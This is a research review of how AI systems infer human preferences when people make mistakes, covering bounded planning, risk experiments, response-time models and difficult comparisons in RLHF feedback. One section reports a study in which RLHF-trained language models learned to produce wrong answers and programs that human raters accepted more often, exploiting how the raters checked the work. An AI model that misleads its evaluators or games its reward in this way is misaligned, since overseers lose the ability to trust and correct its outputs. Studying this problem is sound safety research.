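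| Task | Possible goals | Limited planning, ¼ | Limited planning, ¾ | Softmax, ¼ | Softmax, ¾ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 53% | 67% | 42% | 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 74% | 44% | 80% |
| Spelling with blocks | 5 | 78% | 91% | 73% | 96% |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | 65% | 87% | 94% | 100% |

The limited planner did better early on in three of the tasks, but softmax had overtaken it in all of them by the later point. As an agent gets close to its goal, an observer can often tell what the goal is without understanding the agent's detours. A good model of mistakes matters most when the observer has to judge early, as an assistant usually does, or when the person never reaches the goal.

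### Mistaken goals, plans and actions

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) adds two other kinds of mistake to this model. A person can briefly confuse the goal with something similar, for example by starting to spell "paer" with lettered blocks when they want to spell "pear". They can also carry out a step wrongly, for instance by dropping a block in the wrong place.

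The researchers invented 16 sequences each for the gem game and the spelling game, many of them containing a particular kind of mistake. They showed the gem sequences to 18 people and the spelling sequences to 27, and paid them more for giving a higher probability to the true goal. The full model's estimates correlated with people's average answers at 0.87 in the gem game and 0.86 in the spelling game. Overall, it matched people's answers better than any version that left out a kind of mistake.

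In one sequence, an agent that wants the red gem uses a key too early and locks itself out. People recognised its goal as soon as it opened the first door, even though they could see that it would never reach the gem. The softmax model instead lowered the probability that the agent wanted the red gem and raised the probability that it wanted the yellow one, which it could reach without a key. A softmax over true values makes it very unlikely that someone will put their own goal out of reach, so the model treats the failure as evidence that they wanted something else. This misattribution is especially harmful because an assistant using the model would abandon the goal just when the person needed help with it.

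Simpler models sometimes did as well or better. When the only mistakes were badly executed steps, models that included only that kind of mistake fitted people's answers slightly better than the full model. In the spelling game, softmax also did well when the plans were short-sighted. Alanqary and colleagues suggest this is because those mistakes took only one or two moves to undo, so they looked much like random slips.

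The researchers fitted each model's settings to the same human answers they used to compare the models. The full model's advantage held across most of the settings they tried, so it probably doesn't come from overfitting. But in the gem game, the best softmax precision was the lowest of the six they tried, so a lower one might have done better.

Both comparisons show how people interpret others' mistakes. They are not direct evidence of how people make mistakes themselves, because the researchers designed the paths. People could guess goals well while having the wrong idea of how others plan.

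### Foresight that changes with the situation

The puzzle experiments described earlier suggest that people plan further ahead in some situations than in others. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) estimates a reward and lets the planning depth depend on the situation.

The starting point is adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which alternates between two kinds of training. The first trains a simulated person to maximize the current estimate of the reward. The second adjusts that estimate to give real people's actions a higher reward than the simulated person's. Training continues until the two sets of actions are hard to tell apart.

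Kim and colleagues replace the single simulated person with four, who share one reward but add it up over different numbers of steps. These are 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps in a road-crossing game, and 12, 16, 20 and 24 steps (about 2.4 to 4.8 seconds) in a driving game. After training, another program learns how much weight to give each of the four in each situation by making the participant's recorded actions as probable as possible.

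The researchers fitted the model separately to 52 people who played the crossing game and 47 who played the driving game. They then tested it on maps and traffic they had held back. The table shows how often people took the action that each method predicted as most likely.

| Method | Crossing | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial method | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One planning depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
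| Mixture of depths, fixed within each round | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Mixture of depths, varying with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Copying actions without learning a reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Letting the depth vary accounts for about 3 of the 10 points gained over the standard method in the crossing game, and about 4 of the 9 in the driving game. Part of this gain may have little to do with foresight, because the program that weights the four simulated people learns directly from what the participant did in each situation, a step the standard method lacks. Flexibly mixing four patterns of behaviour could improve predictions even if the participant's planning depth never changed.

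Kim and colleagues tested the depth estimates by simulating players whose depths they knew. In the crossing game, the model accurately ranked players by how much their depth changed near a vehicle, with a correlation of 0.90. It was less accurate at measuring how much depth varied overall. When simulated players had the same mixture of depths in every situation, the model still estimated more than half as much variation as it did for ordinary simulated players. The simulations also took the four simulated people as given, so they don't test whether real people plan this way.

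The researchers report that people with higher anxiety scores varied their planning depth less in the crossing game, with a correlation of −0.30. After they accounted for how well people played, the correlation weakened to −0.23 and was no longer statistically significant.

### Better predictions, similar preferences

If the standard method mistakes short-sighted planning for preference, a better model of planning should change the estimated reward. But Kim and colleagues found that the two methods estimated similar rewards. For the average participant, the estimates had a correlation of about 0.75 in the crossing game and 0.86 in the driving game.

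The reward also changes when the same method runs again on the same data from a different random start. In the crossing game, the rewards from two runs of the new method correlated at about 0.80, and those from two runs of the standard method at about 0.85. In the driving game, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.83. So switching methods changed the reward only slightly more than a rerun did in the crossing game, and no more than a rerun did in the driving game.

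A model can predict actions better without inferring a different preference. Suppose a walker can see both stars on nine walks out of ten and always chooses B when both are visible. On the tenth walk, B is out of sight and the walker goes to A. Softmax and limited planning both imply that B is better, but only the model of limited planning predicts the tenth walk. The two models would lead to different inferred preferences if B were usually out of sight, as in the simulations by Chan and colleagues where a short-sighted agent headed for the nearer reward.

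The crossing game shows how planning can explain a person's behaviour without a change in the reward. Kim and colleagues divided the game into ten kinds of situation, according to whether the person was on the road and how close the cars were. Both methods estimated a reward that favoured stepping forward over waiting in all ten, although participants waited more often than they stepped forward in six. This makes sense because someone who waits for a car to pass still wants to get across.

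The similarity may also arise because this model limits planning only mildly. The walker who looks three steps ahead acts as if star B did not exist. Kim and colleagues' simulated people instead add a learned estimate of what lies beyond the last step they plan. If that estimate were perfect, all four would act the same way, because they would learn nothing new by looking further ahead. A model with a hard limit, like the walker's, could change the estimated preferences much more.

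The two methods could also estimate similar rewards and both be wrong, because they learn from the same actions and could make the same error in interpreting them. Kim and colleagues describe the estimated reward as a summary of what the person seemed to value in that game. They say they don't treat it as the person's true reward, because different combinations of reward and planning can produce the same behaviour.

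In both games, the most accurate method copied people's actions without learning a reward. In the driving game, a simple rule based on the time left before a collision was equally accurate. Accurate predictions are therefore weak evidence that a program has learned what someone wants. Checking predictions is still useful, because a model that predicts badly is probably wrong about the preferences, the planning or both.

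### When people plan in some other way

A model of limited planning has to specify how people search, and people may search differently. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested their program on simulated agents that used different planning methods from the one it assumed. Three quarters of the way through the spelling game, the program normally identified the goal 87% of the time, but this fell to 43% when the agents used a cruder rule to judge how close they were to finishing. In the gem game, the program's accuracy rose from 73% to 90% when the agents used a better rule than it assumed.

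Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the results are poor partly because the agents' behaviour is so erratic that it would be hard for any method to interpret. This is plausible. Chan and colleagues also found that a program can do well when it assumes the wrong amount of bias, as long as it assumes the right kind. But in both studies, the agents' planning limits were roughly the kind the program assumed.

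People can also fail for reasons unrelated to how far they search. Some drop a plan at the first large loss, as in the experiment by Huys and colleagues, and others may not notice something important. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) simulates a driver who pays unequal attention to obstacles such as ice and traffic cones. It then fits a standard model to 100 of the driver's journeys, adjusting the reward, the softmax precision, the rate of random actions and the discount for later rewards. In one simple scenario, no combination of these settings could reproduce the driver's behaviour.

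Faulty memory is another possible cause. *More Than Irrational* (2025) treats people as making sensible decisions from memories that may be incomplete. If a walker saw the orange star a minute ago but forgot where it was, a model with an inference budget would have to explain the walk to the blue star as the result of a short search. The model might still avoid inferring a false preference for blue, but it would be a poor guide to helping the walker, who needs a reminder rather than more time to think.

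An analyst can add attention, memory and other limits to the model, but each addition gives the model another way to explain the same choice. One way to address this is to choose test situations that reveal as much as possible about how a person plans, as *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) does. For example, placing star B six steps away distinguishes someone who looks three steps ahead from someone who looks eight, while placing it two steps away does not. This work estimates the limits on a person's planning but not what the person wants.

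### The cost of simulating a planner

Simulating a search takes far more computation than a softmax over two known values, which is a single line of arithmetic. The program also has to repeat the simulation for every goal or reward the person might have. In Kim and colleagues' study, training with four planning depths took 4.0 to 4.4 times as much computing time as the standard method.

Limited planning can also save time, because softmax requires the value of each action, and calculating those values in a long task means solving the whole problem first. In the gem game, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' program took an average of 0.86 seconds per observed step. An ordinary softmax program took 154 seconds and still hadn't finished calculating the values. A softmax program that was told in advance which situations would come up took 7 seconds. It was faster than the limited planner in the other three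 tasks, but a program that watches a person in real time wouldn't have this information. Kim and colleagues also cite 2024 work on route prediction by Matt Barnes and colleagues, in which looking only ten steps ahead predicted routes at least as well as planning all the way to the destination.

The problem is harder for robots that handle real objects, because a planner has to work out grips and movements as well as the order of steps. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) describes the usual calculation as intractable for such tasks and replaces it with a faster approximation. The robot watches one to three demonstrations, and an AI model that processes images and text generates possible goals the person might have had. A planner then scores how sensible the demonstrations would be under each goal. Scoring the goals this way raised the robot's success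 rate on new scenes by 34 percentage points after one demonstration and 28 after three, compared with systems that didn't.

Zandonati and colleagues account for mistakes with softmax noise, both in the choice of a plan and in the movements that carry it out. A demonstrator who misses a good plan because it is hard to find would therefore look the same as one who chose a worse plan by accident. A program can use a planner to infer what someone wants without modelling the limits of that person's own planning.

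### Tests with known human goals

The best evidence that these models help would come from testing them on people whose preferences are already known. Most studies in this section did not do this. Jacob and colleagues used simulated agents in a maze, Alanqary and colleagues asked people to interpret invented mistakes, and Kim and colleagues compared two estimated rewards with each other.

The colour game is an exception, because the experimenters told each speaker which patch to describe. In that game, the latent budget model did about as well as softmax. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also recorded five people playing the gem and spelling games, with 30 attempts per person. Three quarters of the way through an attempt, their program identified the goal 79% of the time in the gem game (chance was 33%) and 73% of the time in the spelling game (chance was 20%). So the program worked on real human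 planning, but the test did not compare it with a softmax program.

In these tests, the program only had to pick the right goal from a short list. An assistant would often need to know how much more a person wants one thing than another, such as whether the orange star is worth an extra ten minutes of walking.

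## What evidence can separate difficulty from preference

Two people may each take 62% of the complex gambles they see even though one values each gamble at 2 more than the safe payment and has a precision of 0.25, while the other values it at 0.5 more and has a precision of 1. The choice rate depends only on the product of precision and value gap, so observing ten thousand more choices would measure that product better but wouldn't separate the two. Statisticians call this an identification problem because several answers fit equally well however much data there is.

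### Wants and failings

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the problem goes well beyond a lack of precision. They assume an observer who knows what a person does in every situation and what each action leads to, which is more than any real observer knows. The observer has to split this behaviour into a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into actions and includes all the person's biases and limits.

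Any reward can fit the observed behaviour, because for every reward some planner would produce that behaviour. The walker who settles for the blue star could want nothing and walk there out of habit. They could also plan perfectly and want to make exactly the moves they make, or want to avoid those moves and always choose the worst action for that goal. If people always acted optimally, an observer could rule out most wrong rewards by watching them in enough different environments. That may not work when the planner is unknown. Whatever an assistant does in that case, its loss would be at least half the worst possible loss under some reward that fits the behaviour.

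The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and by this measure the absurd explanations are close to the simplest possible. Every explanation has to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a bare description of it, and the absurd ones add only a line or two of code to that description. A sensible explanation also has a counterpart of nearly the same length that reverses both the reward and the planner's response to it, which implies that the person hates everything they seem to like.

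Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones. It has to specify, for instance, how far an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay, and why the shift is larger for chocolate than for wine. They offer this as a conjecture, and program lengths depend on the programming language. But the twin alone shows that we can't use simplicity to distinguish a reward from its opposite, at least in any language that can express the reversal briefly.

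People often agree about what someone wants and when that person has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that these assumptions don't come from observation alone. A fixed-precision softmax is one such assumption. Other evidence can replace it only when combined with another assumption about people, though that assumption may be easier to believe.

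### Gambles with the risk taken out

Researchers who use parallel tasks assume that people make similar errors whether or not a question has a right answer. Enke and Shubatt used their average-payout task only to measure how hard each pair of gambles is. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, makes the stronger claim that parallel tasks also show which apparent tastes are mistakes.

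Oprea describes a gamble as a set of 100 boxes, such as 90 that each contain $25 and 10 that are empty. In the ordinary version, the participant gets the contents of one box opened at random. In its "mirror", the participant gets the total of all the boxes divided by 100, which is $22.50 for certain. Because the mirror involves no risk, a participant's attitude to risk can't justify valuing it at anything other than $22.50.

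People usually value a small chance of a prize at more than its average payout and a large chance at less, and do the opposite with losses. Economists call this the fourfold pattern, and prospect theory attributes it to people giving small probabilities too much weight. In Oprea's main experiment, 184 people valued gambles and mirrors by comparing them with a list of sure amounts. The fourfold pattern was 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the gambles, and loss aversion was 80% as strong. People whose valuations of gambles strayed further from the average payout also tended to stray further on mirrors, with a correlation of 0.68. Only 14% of participants showed these patterns in gambles but not in mirrors.

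Replacing the 100 boxes with four, which makes the sums much easier, changed little. When students played for five times the money, the figures fell to 82% for the fourfold pattern and 54% for loss aversion. Oprea concludes that these patterns are largely mistakes caused by complexity and are weak evidence of what people want. If so, a program that learns from choices between gambles should disregard much of the attitude to risk it seems to find.

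Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions Under Risk Are Decisions Under Complexity: Comment*, reanalysed the data and attribute the result to a confusing design. Three quarters of the participants had made at least one mistake on the comprehension questions, and these were the people who valued gambles and mirrors alike. They also valued a plainly better option below a worse one 5 to 10 times as often as participants in earlier studies.

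Confusion alone can produce half of the fourfold pattern. People who choose at random from a list running from $0 to $25 will answer $12.50 on average, which is too high for boxes worth $2.50 and too low for boxes worth $22.50. Random choices from a list of losses produce the other half. *New Comment on Oprea (2024)* (Sohn, 2025) also criticizes how the questions were asked, and reports that 55% of participants failed a basic test of whether the method measures values properly. Data Colada, a blog that examines published research, objects that Oprea doesn't explain how complexity would lead to the same predictions as prospect theory.

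Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that the pattern in mirrors disappears only if the critics both drop the 75% and look at the median. The pattern is still present in the mean among the remaining participants. Both sides can be right. If 60% of careful people correctly value a mirror at $22.50 and the rest mistakenly value it at $12.50, the median is $22.50 and the mean is $18.50.

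The dispute matters because people can get a mirror wrong for two reasons. They may find it hard to work out what the boxes are worth, or they may mistake the mirror for a gamble. In the second case, they have applied a real preference for caution to the wrong problem, so the mistake isn't evidence against that preference.

### Three tests that disagree

*When Are Decisions Improvable* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) studied this question with more than 4,000 people. In the main experiment, participants chose between a sure amount and a chance of winning $30. The sure amount was $1 above the gamble's average payout in half of the choices and $1 below it in the other half. A person who cared only about the average payout would take the sure amount half the time, and so would a person who chose at random. Participants took it about three quarters of the time. Because the choices were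 balanced, noise that pulls choices towards an even split can't explain this result.

The researchers used three tests to find out whether this caution was a mistake. They asked participants to write down the chances and payments of each option, had them rate their confidence in each choice from 0 to 100, and set a parallel task that replaced the gamble with its average payout, written as a formula.

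| Test | How often people took the sure amount | What the test implies |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 67% if they described the options wrongly, 75% if correctly | Caution is not a mistake |
| Confidence | 43% if confidence was below 50, 78% otherwise | A lack of caution is the mistake |
| Parallel task | 76% with risk, 64% without | Caution is a mistake |

Bernheim and colleagues criticize all three. The test of understanding misses too many errors. In the riskless task, which has one right answer, people who had just described both options correctly made about a quarter of the wrong choices.

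The parallel task has the weakness that Oprea's critics complained of. In 12% of the riskless tasks, people's descriptions showed that they thought the outcome was uncertain. They chose the option with the plainly stated amount 71% of the time in these cases and 53% of the time in the others. The researchers then ran an experiment with 1,200 people in a format close to Oprea's. Participants who saw a reminder that the task involved no risk also chose the plainly stated amount 53% of the time, while the figure for real gambles was 76%. These participants still got 27% of the riskless questions wrong, so difficulty was causing many errors, but the errors no longer leaned towards caution.

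According to Bernheim and colleagues, Oprea has also argued that people who fail the comprehension questions are inattentive and take the same shortcuts in every task. If so, people who passed should be less cautious with real gambles. In the 1,200-person experiment, those who passed were slightly more cautious, taking the sure amount 81% of the time compared with 75% for the rest, although Oprea's own data show a slight tendency in the opposite direction.

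One kind of false preference survived these checks. In a further experiment, 375 people calculated the payments before choosing, and most of their answers were right. When the second option was better, they chose it 93% of the time if only the first option had required a calculation, but 84% if only the second had. When the first option was better, it made almost no difference which one they had to calculate. The researchers think people avoid a calculated amount because they don't quite trust their own arithmetic. In a softmax fit, this would look like a dislike of amounts written as formulas.

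These results weaken the case for treating ordinary risk aversion as an error. They are less of a problem for Enke and Shubatt's method, which needs the parallel task to rank problems by difficulty but not to show which way people lean.

### Asking people how sure they are

Cognitive uncertainty, people's own estimate of the chance that they chose wrongly, would not separate difficulty from preference even if people could estimate this chance perfectly. The two people who take 62% of the complex gambles would both say 38%, so their reports would reveal the same product as their choices do.

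Stated confidence can still help separate difficulty from preference. A single choice shows only which option a person picked, while a stated probability also shows how sure they were, so an observer needs fewer probabilities than choices. Confidence can also help explain a person's choices when the two conflict. Someone who nearly always turns down complex gambles and feels sure about it probably dislikes them. Someone who turns them down just as often but says there is a 40% chance they are wrong is more likely to be following a rule of thumb.

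People report less than full confidence in a choice for different reasons. Bernheim and colleagues had 600 people rate eight possible reasons why they had been less than fully confident. For gambles, the top-rated reason in 50% of cases was that the chosen option was risky. Reasons that point to a mistake, such as using a doubtful shortcut or not having understood the options, came first in only 22% of cases for gambles, compared with 52% for riskless choices.

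The standard question about cognitive uncertainty is more precise, since it asks how certain people are that a choice is "actually your best decision", given their preferences. With that wording, reasons that point to a mistake came first in 38% of the gambles, and other reasons came first in 81% (the total exceeds 100% because of ties). People can also be wrong about their own reasons, although most participants passed a test on telling the eight reasons apart.

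The measure works better when a question has a right answer. In the riskless tasks, confident people were much more likely to be correct, and Enke and Shubatt similarly found that stated and actual error rates rose together across problems. The measure fails when people don't know they are making a mistake. For example, a walker who doesn't know there is a route to the orange star will feel quite certain about choosing the blue star.

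### Asking again, or offering help

Repeating a question to the same person doesn't separate precision (how consistently they choose the option they prefer) from value (how strongly they prefer it). One person may have a weak preference for complex gambles and choose precisely, while another has a stronger preference but makes more errors. Both can take 62% of complex gambles and change their minds equally often when the questions are repeated.

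Some inconsistencies prove that a person has made an error. In 1,614 cases, participants in the experiments by Bernheim and colleagues chose between a gamble and a sure amount just above its average payoff, and between the same gamble and a sure amount just below it. In 6% of these cases, they chose the gamble over the higher amount but the lower amount over the gamble. No stable preference for more money over less can produce both choices, though a person who hardly cares which option they get could lose little by making them. Mistakes that always go in the same direction never produce this kind of contradiction, so the walker can go to the blue star every day and remain consistent.

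Changing the difficulty is more promising, because the two explanations then make different predictions. Suppose someone explains the complex gambles so well that they become as easy to judge as the simple ones. If the gambles are worth 2 more to the person and only the precision was low, the person should now take 88% of them. If the gambles are worth 0.5 more, the rate should stay at 62%.

The help must leave the option itself unchanged, because a person who dislikes gambles with many outcomes may accept a version with only two. It also must not tell people what to choose. Enke and Shubatt changed participants' choices just by telling them what economists had preferred, and a walker might follow an arrow to the orange star out of obedience. A map that shows the routes to both stars would be a fairer test.

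Bernheim and colleagues found that when participants wrote out the chances and payments before choosing instead of afterwards, wrong answers in the riskless task fell from 24% to 11%, but the share taking the sure amount over a gamble fell only from 76% to 74%. This suggests that misreading the gamble was not why people were cautious. It is weaker evidence about difficulty in weighing the options, because someone can write down an 80% chance of $30 and still not know how much to mind the other 20%.

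More time is another form of help. Chess players make fewer mistakes in slower games, especially when the win is many moves away. But extra time doesn't help a person who stops planning at the first large loss and never returns to that option, so a choice that stays the same with more time may still be an error.

### What response times measure

People tend to choose faster when one option is much better than the other. The drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use for quick decisions between two options, explains why. In the model, a person keeps a running total of noisy evidence about which option is better. The total starts at zero and drifts towards the better option at an average rate v, while random noise pushes it up and down. The person picks the better option if the total reaches +a first, and the worse one if it reaches −a first.

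With noise of standard deviation 1 per unit of time, the model gives

P(better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2 × a × v))

mean decision time = (a / v) × tanh(a × v)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. The time spent on reading and clicking comes on top.

The drift depends on the value gap and on how quickly the person can turn that gap into evidence:

v = k × gap

Putting this into the first formula gives the two-option softmax, with a precision of 2 × a × k. In this model, precision can therefore be low because a person settles for little evidence (a low a) or because the evidence builds up slowly (a low k).

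Response times can help separate difficulty from preference when errors come from haste. In a drift-diffusion model with a drift of 0.5, a boundary of 0.5 and a time unit of 10 seconds, a person picks the better option 62% of the time and takes 2.4 seconds on average. If they wait for twice as much evidence, they are right 73% of the time but take 9.2 seconds. A softmax fit would give a larger value gap in the second case, but the longer times show that the person was being more careful.

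They don't help when difficulty slows the build-up of evidence. The table keeps the boundary at 0.5, so that precision equals k.

| Decision | Gap | k | Drift | Better option chosen | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, large gap | 2 | 1 | 2 | 88% | 1.9 s |
| Easy, small gap | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 62% | 2.4 s |
| Hard, large gap | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 62% | 2.4 s |

The last two rows have the same averages and the same full distribution of response times, for both right and wrong choices, because the gap and k enter the model only through their product. Even unlimited choices with perfectly measured response times couldn't distinguish the hard decision with a large gap from the easy one with a small gap.

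### Speed as strength of preference

Several recent methods for training reward models use response times to estimate how strongly a person prefers one option. The drift-diffusion model gives a reason to try this. If each choice of the better option scores 1 and each choice of the worse one scores −1, the average score is tanh(a × v). Dividing it by the mean time gives v / a, which is proportional to the drift. In the table, this ratio is four times as high in the first row as in the second, and so is the gap. But the ratio is also four times as high in the first row as in the third, even though those two rows have the same gap.

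*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses only the order of response times. It groups comparisons, for instance by rater, and ranks those in each group from fastest to slowest. It then trains a reward model to give the faster choices larger differences in reward. In simulations, the method needed 61 to 83% as much data to match an ordinary reward model.

Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that response times also depend on the rater's speed and the complexity of the task. Grouping comparisons by rater deals with differences in speed. For task complexity, they suggest grouping by features such as the complexity of the text, which works if the comparisons in a group are about equally hard. If they aren't, the method can rank them in the wrong order. With the settings in the table, an easy comparison with a gap of 1 takes 2.3 seconds on average, so the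 method would tend to rank it above the hard comparison with a gap of 2.

The simulations don't test for this, because they generated response times only from the value gap, random noise and a separate speed for each group of comparisons. The other experiments replaced response times with agreement between raters for text and simulated scores for control tasks.

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, train a small neural network to infer a new person's reward from examples of that person's choices. They prove that choices alone can leave the network with a lasting error, and report that adding response times makes the reward identifiable. The proof covers only what this network can extract from choices. Their model assumes that everyone follows a two-option softmax with the same fixed precision, and under that assumption an ordinary logistic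 regression would recover the reward from enough varied choices. Because precision doesn't vary in their model, the result doesn't show that response times can separate a small difference in reward from low precision.

Both methods may still predict choices better when difficulty varies, because each response time gives a graded, though noisy, measurement of k × gap, while a choice shows only which option the person picked. But the methods then learn the product k × gap more quickly, and treating that product as strength of preference again attributes effects of difficulty to preference.

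There is good reason to think that k varies. In the experiments with routes, logic puzzles and knapsacks, each question had two possible answers, one of them correct. People spent longer on the hard problems and still got more of them wrong. A program that treated faster choices as stronger preferences would infer that people cared less about being right on the hard problems. *Analyzing the Impact of Choice Complexity on Risky Choices*, which applies the drift-diffusion model to gambles, likewise finds that complexity affects response times and the consistency of choices.

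To interpret response times, a researcher has to measure k separately for each kind of decision. One way is to add a known amount of value to an option and see how much the drift changes. Suppose every payout of the complex gamble rises by 1. If k is 0.25, the drift rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and the person takes the gamble 68% of the time. If k is 1, the drift rises from 0.5 to 1.5 and they take it 82% of the time. Choices alone would show this difference, as they did with gambles that paid 1 and 3 more than the safe payment, but a researcher who also measures response times should need fewer choices. The same approach could work for two flats, by lowering the rent on one. The change must have a known value to the person and must not make the options harder or easier to compare.

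## Difficult comparisons in the human feedback that trains AI systems

People who rate chatbot responses often have to compare two long texts on a subject they know little about, but the usual training method treats every comparison as equally hard.

### One precision for every pair

Developers train a reward model, the network that scores responses, by adjusting it to reduce a loss. For one comparison, the loss is

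loss = −log(1 / (1 + exp(−β × (reward of chosen response − reward of rejected response))))

The expression inside the logarithm is the two-option softmax probability of the rater's actual choice. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard loss without β, which amounts to a precision of 1 for every pair, whether the rater is comparing two short greetings or two long programs.

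If 60% of raters pick one response, the best-fitting difference in reward between the two responses is log(60/40), or about 0.4, whether the raters found the comparison easy or could barely understand either one. Developers then train the chatbot to write responses with high rewards.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It scores a response by how much likelier the chatbot has become to write it since training began. DPO also has a parameter called β, which controls how far the chatbot can move from its starting point, but developers use one value for every pair here too.

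### A bug that few raters find

Suppose two programs solve the same problem, but one has a bug that appears only with very large inputs. A rater who knows about the bug values the correct program at 3 more than the buggy one, and so picks it 95% of the time. Raters who miss the bug judge by appearance. The table shows how much higher a reward model would score the correct program if it fitted the raters' choices on this pair exactly. In the last column, raters who miss the bug pick the buggy program 70% of the time because it has neater comments.

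| Raters who find the bug | Programs look equally good | Buggy program looks better |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 0.2 | −0.6 |

The bug is equally harmful in every row. When only 10% of raters find it, the reward model gives it almost no weight if the programs look alike, and ranks the buggy program higher if the buggy one looks better. As with the walker in the maze, lower precision could explain the small difference (0.2) but not the reversed ranking (−0.6).

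A real reward model learns from many pairs at once, so it would learn a general pattern, such as giving more weight to neat comments than to correct handling of large inputs. A chatbot trained on these rewards gets much more reward for removing bugs that raters notice, but little or no extra reward for removing other bugs.

### Raters scored against known answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human feedback makes a model's mistakes harder to catch. They trained small language models on two tasks and had people check output from before and after training. In the reading task, 35 people had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right, given the model's argument for one of them. In the programming task, 10 students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was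 correct and could run their own tests.

| Task and source of the reward | Rater errors, before | Rater errors, after | Wrong outputs accepted, before | Wrong outputs accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot comparisons | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

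Raters approved more of the output after training, although it was hardly more correct. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the reading task, a rater who accepted a wrong answer lost $1.50 in both conditions, so a fixed-precision softmax over pay predicts no change in approval. Readers also used the full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's output, so laziness doesn't explain the rise either.

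After training, the model's wrong programs were harder to read and could pass all three to five tests that a rater wrote, whereas before training they typically failed the first. The test result is less surprising than it sounds, because the model was rewarded for programs that passed the benchmark's two simplest tests, a reward Wen and colleagues chose to imitate how raters check code. The results from the reading task don't have this weakness. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the model's wrong outputs misled people much less often.

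Later work points the same way, though with less evidence from people. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) had language models judge answers first alone and then with their explanations. After one chatbot was trained on example answers, its explanations let the judges catch 72% of the wrong answers to school maths problems that they had accepted without an explanation. After the chatbot was also trained with DPO, the figure was 60%.

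Zhu and colleagues also had 19 students judge answers to competition maths problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time without the explanations and 80.9% with them. Each figure comes from about 150 judgements, so the drop could easily be chance, but the explanations didn't help much.

Neither study sorts questions by difficulty beforehand and compares people's error rates across the levels. Other reports mostly describe the problem. According to *MM-RLHF* (2025), even skilled annotators can struggle to see small differences between long or specialised responses. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that evaluators relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, which can hide factual errors. The experiments with chess moves and gambles still better measure how steeply errors rise with difficulty when the reward for a right answer is fixed.

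### Wrong labels that follow a pattern

Some training methods try to find wrong labels and remove or reverse them. Their designers usually test them on uniform noise, in which every label has the same chance of being wrong. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when that chance depends on the options being compared.

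Their simulated robots learn a reward from comparisons between short clips of movement. A program that knows the true reward supplies the labels, and the researchers then reverse 10 to 40% of them. They compare uniform noise with several patterns:

- Similarity noise reverses more labels when two clips are alike, measured either directly or after a neural network has compressed them.
- Magnitude noise depends on how much the forces in the robot's joints differ between clips, since violent movements can look unstable.
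- Margin noise reverses labels on pairs to which the reward model currently gives nearly equal rewards.
- Hybrid noise combines margin noise with similarity or magnitude noise.

The filter they tested, RIME, treats a label as suspect if it disagrees strongly with the reward model's prediction. One measure of disagreement is −log of the probability the model gave the label. If the model gave the correct label a probability of 95%, a wrong label scores 3.0 and is easy to spot. At 55%, a wrong label scores 0.8 and a correct one 0.6, so no threshold separates them reliably.

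The table shows the average final score of a running robot trained with RIME, where higher is better.

| Labels reversed | Uniform noise | Similarity noise | Margin noise | Similarity and margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 652 | 585 | 550 | 562 |
| 20% | 555 | 568 | 455 | 508 |
| 30% | 473 | 381 | 182 | 295 |
| 40% | 309 | 270 | 2 | 0 |

Results for the other tasks were less clear. For the running robot and two walking robots, patterned noise led to a lower score than uniform noise in 83% of comparisons when 10% of labels were wrong, and in 46%, 75% and 67% at the three higher error rates. For three robot-arm tasks, the percentages at the same four error rates were 100%, 53%, 87% and 73%. These percentages include an artificial pattern that the researchers designed to evade RIME. Each score is an average of only five runs, which often varied widely.

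Li and colleagues infer from a low score that RIME failed to detect the noise. This inference is indirect, because a robot can also score badly when RIME misses only a few noisy labels, if those few are harmful. They also compared RIME with three methods that have no filter, and report that it failed to come first in 94% of cases for the running robot, and in 63% and 56% for the walking ones. A method picked at random from the four would fail to come first 75% of the time, so RIME did worse than chance only for the running robot.

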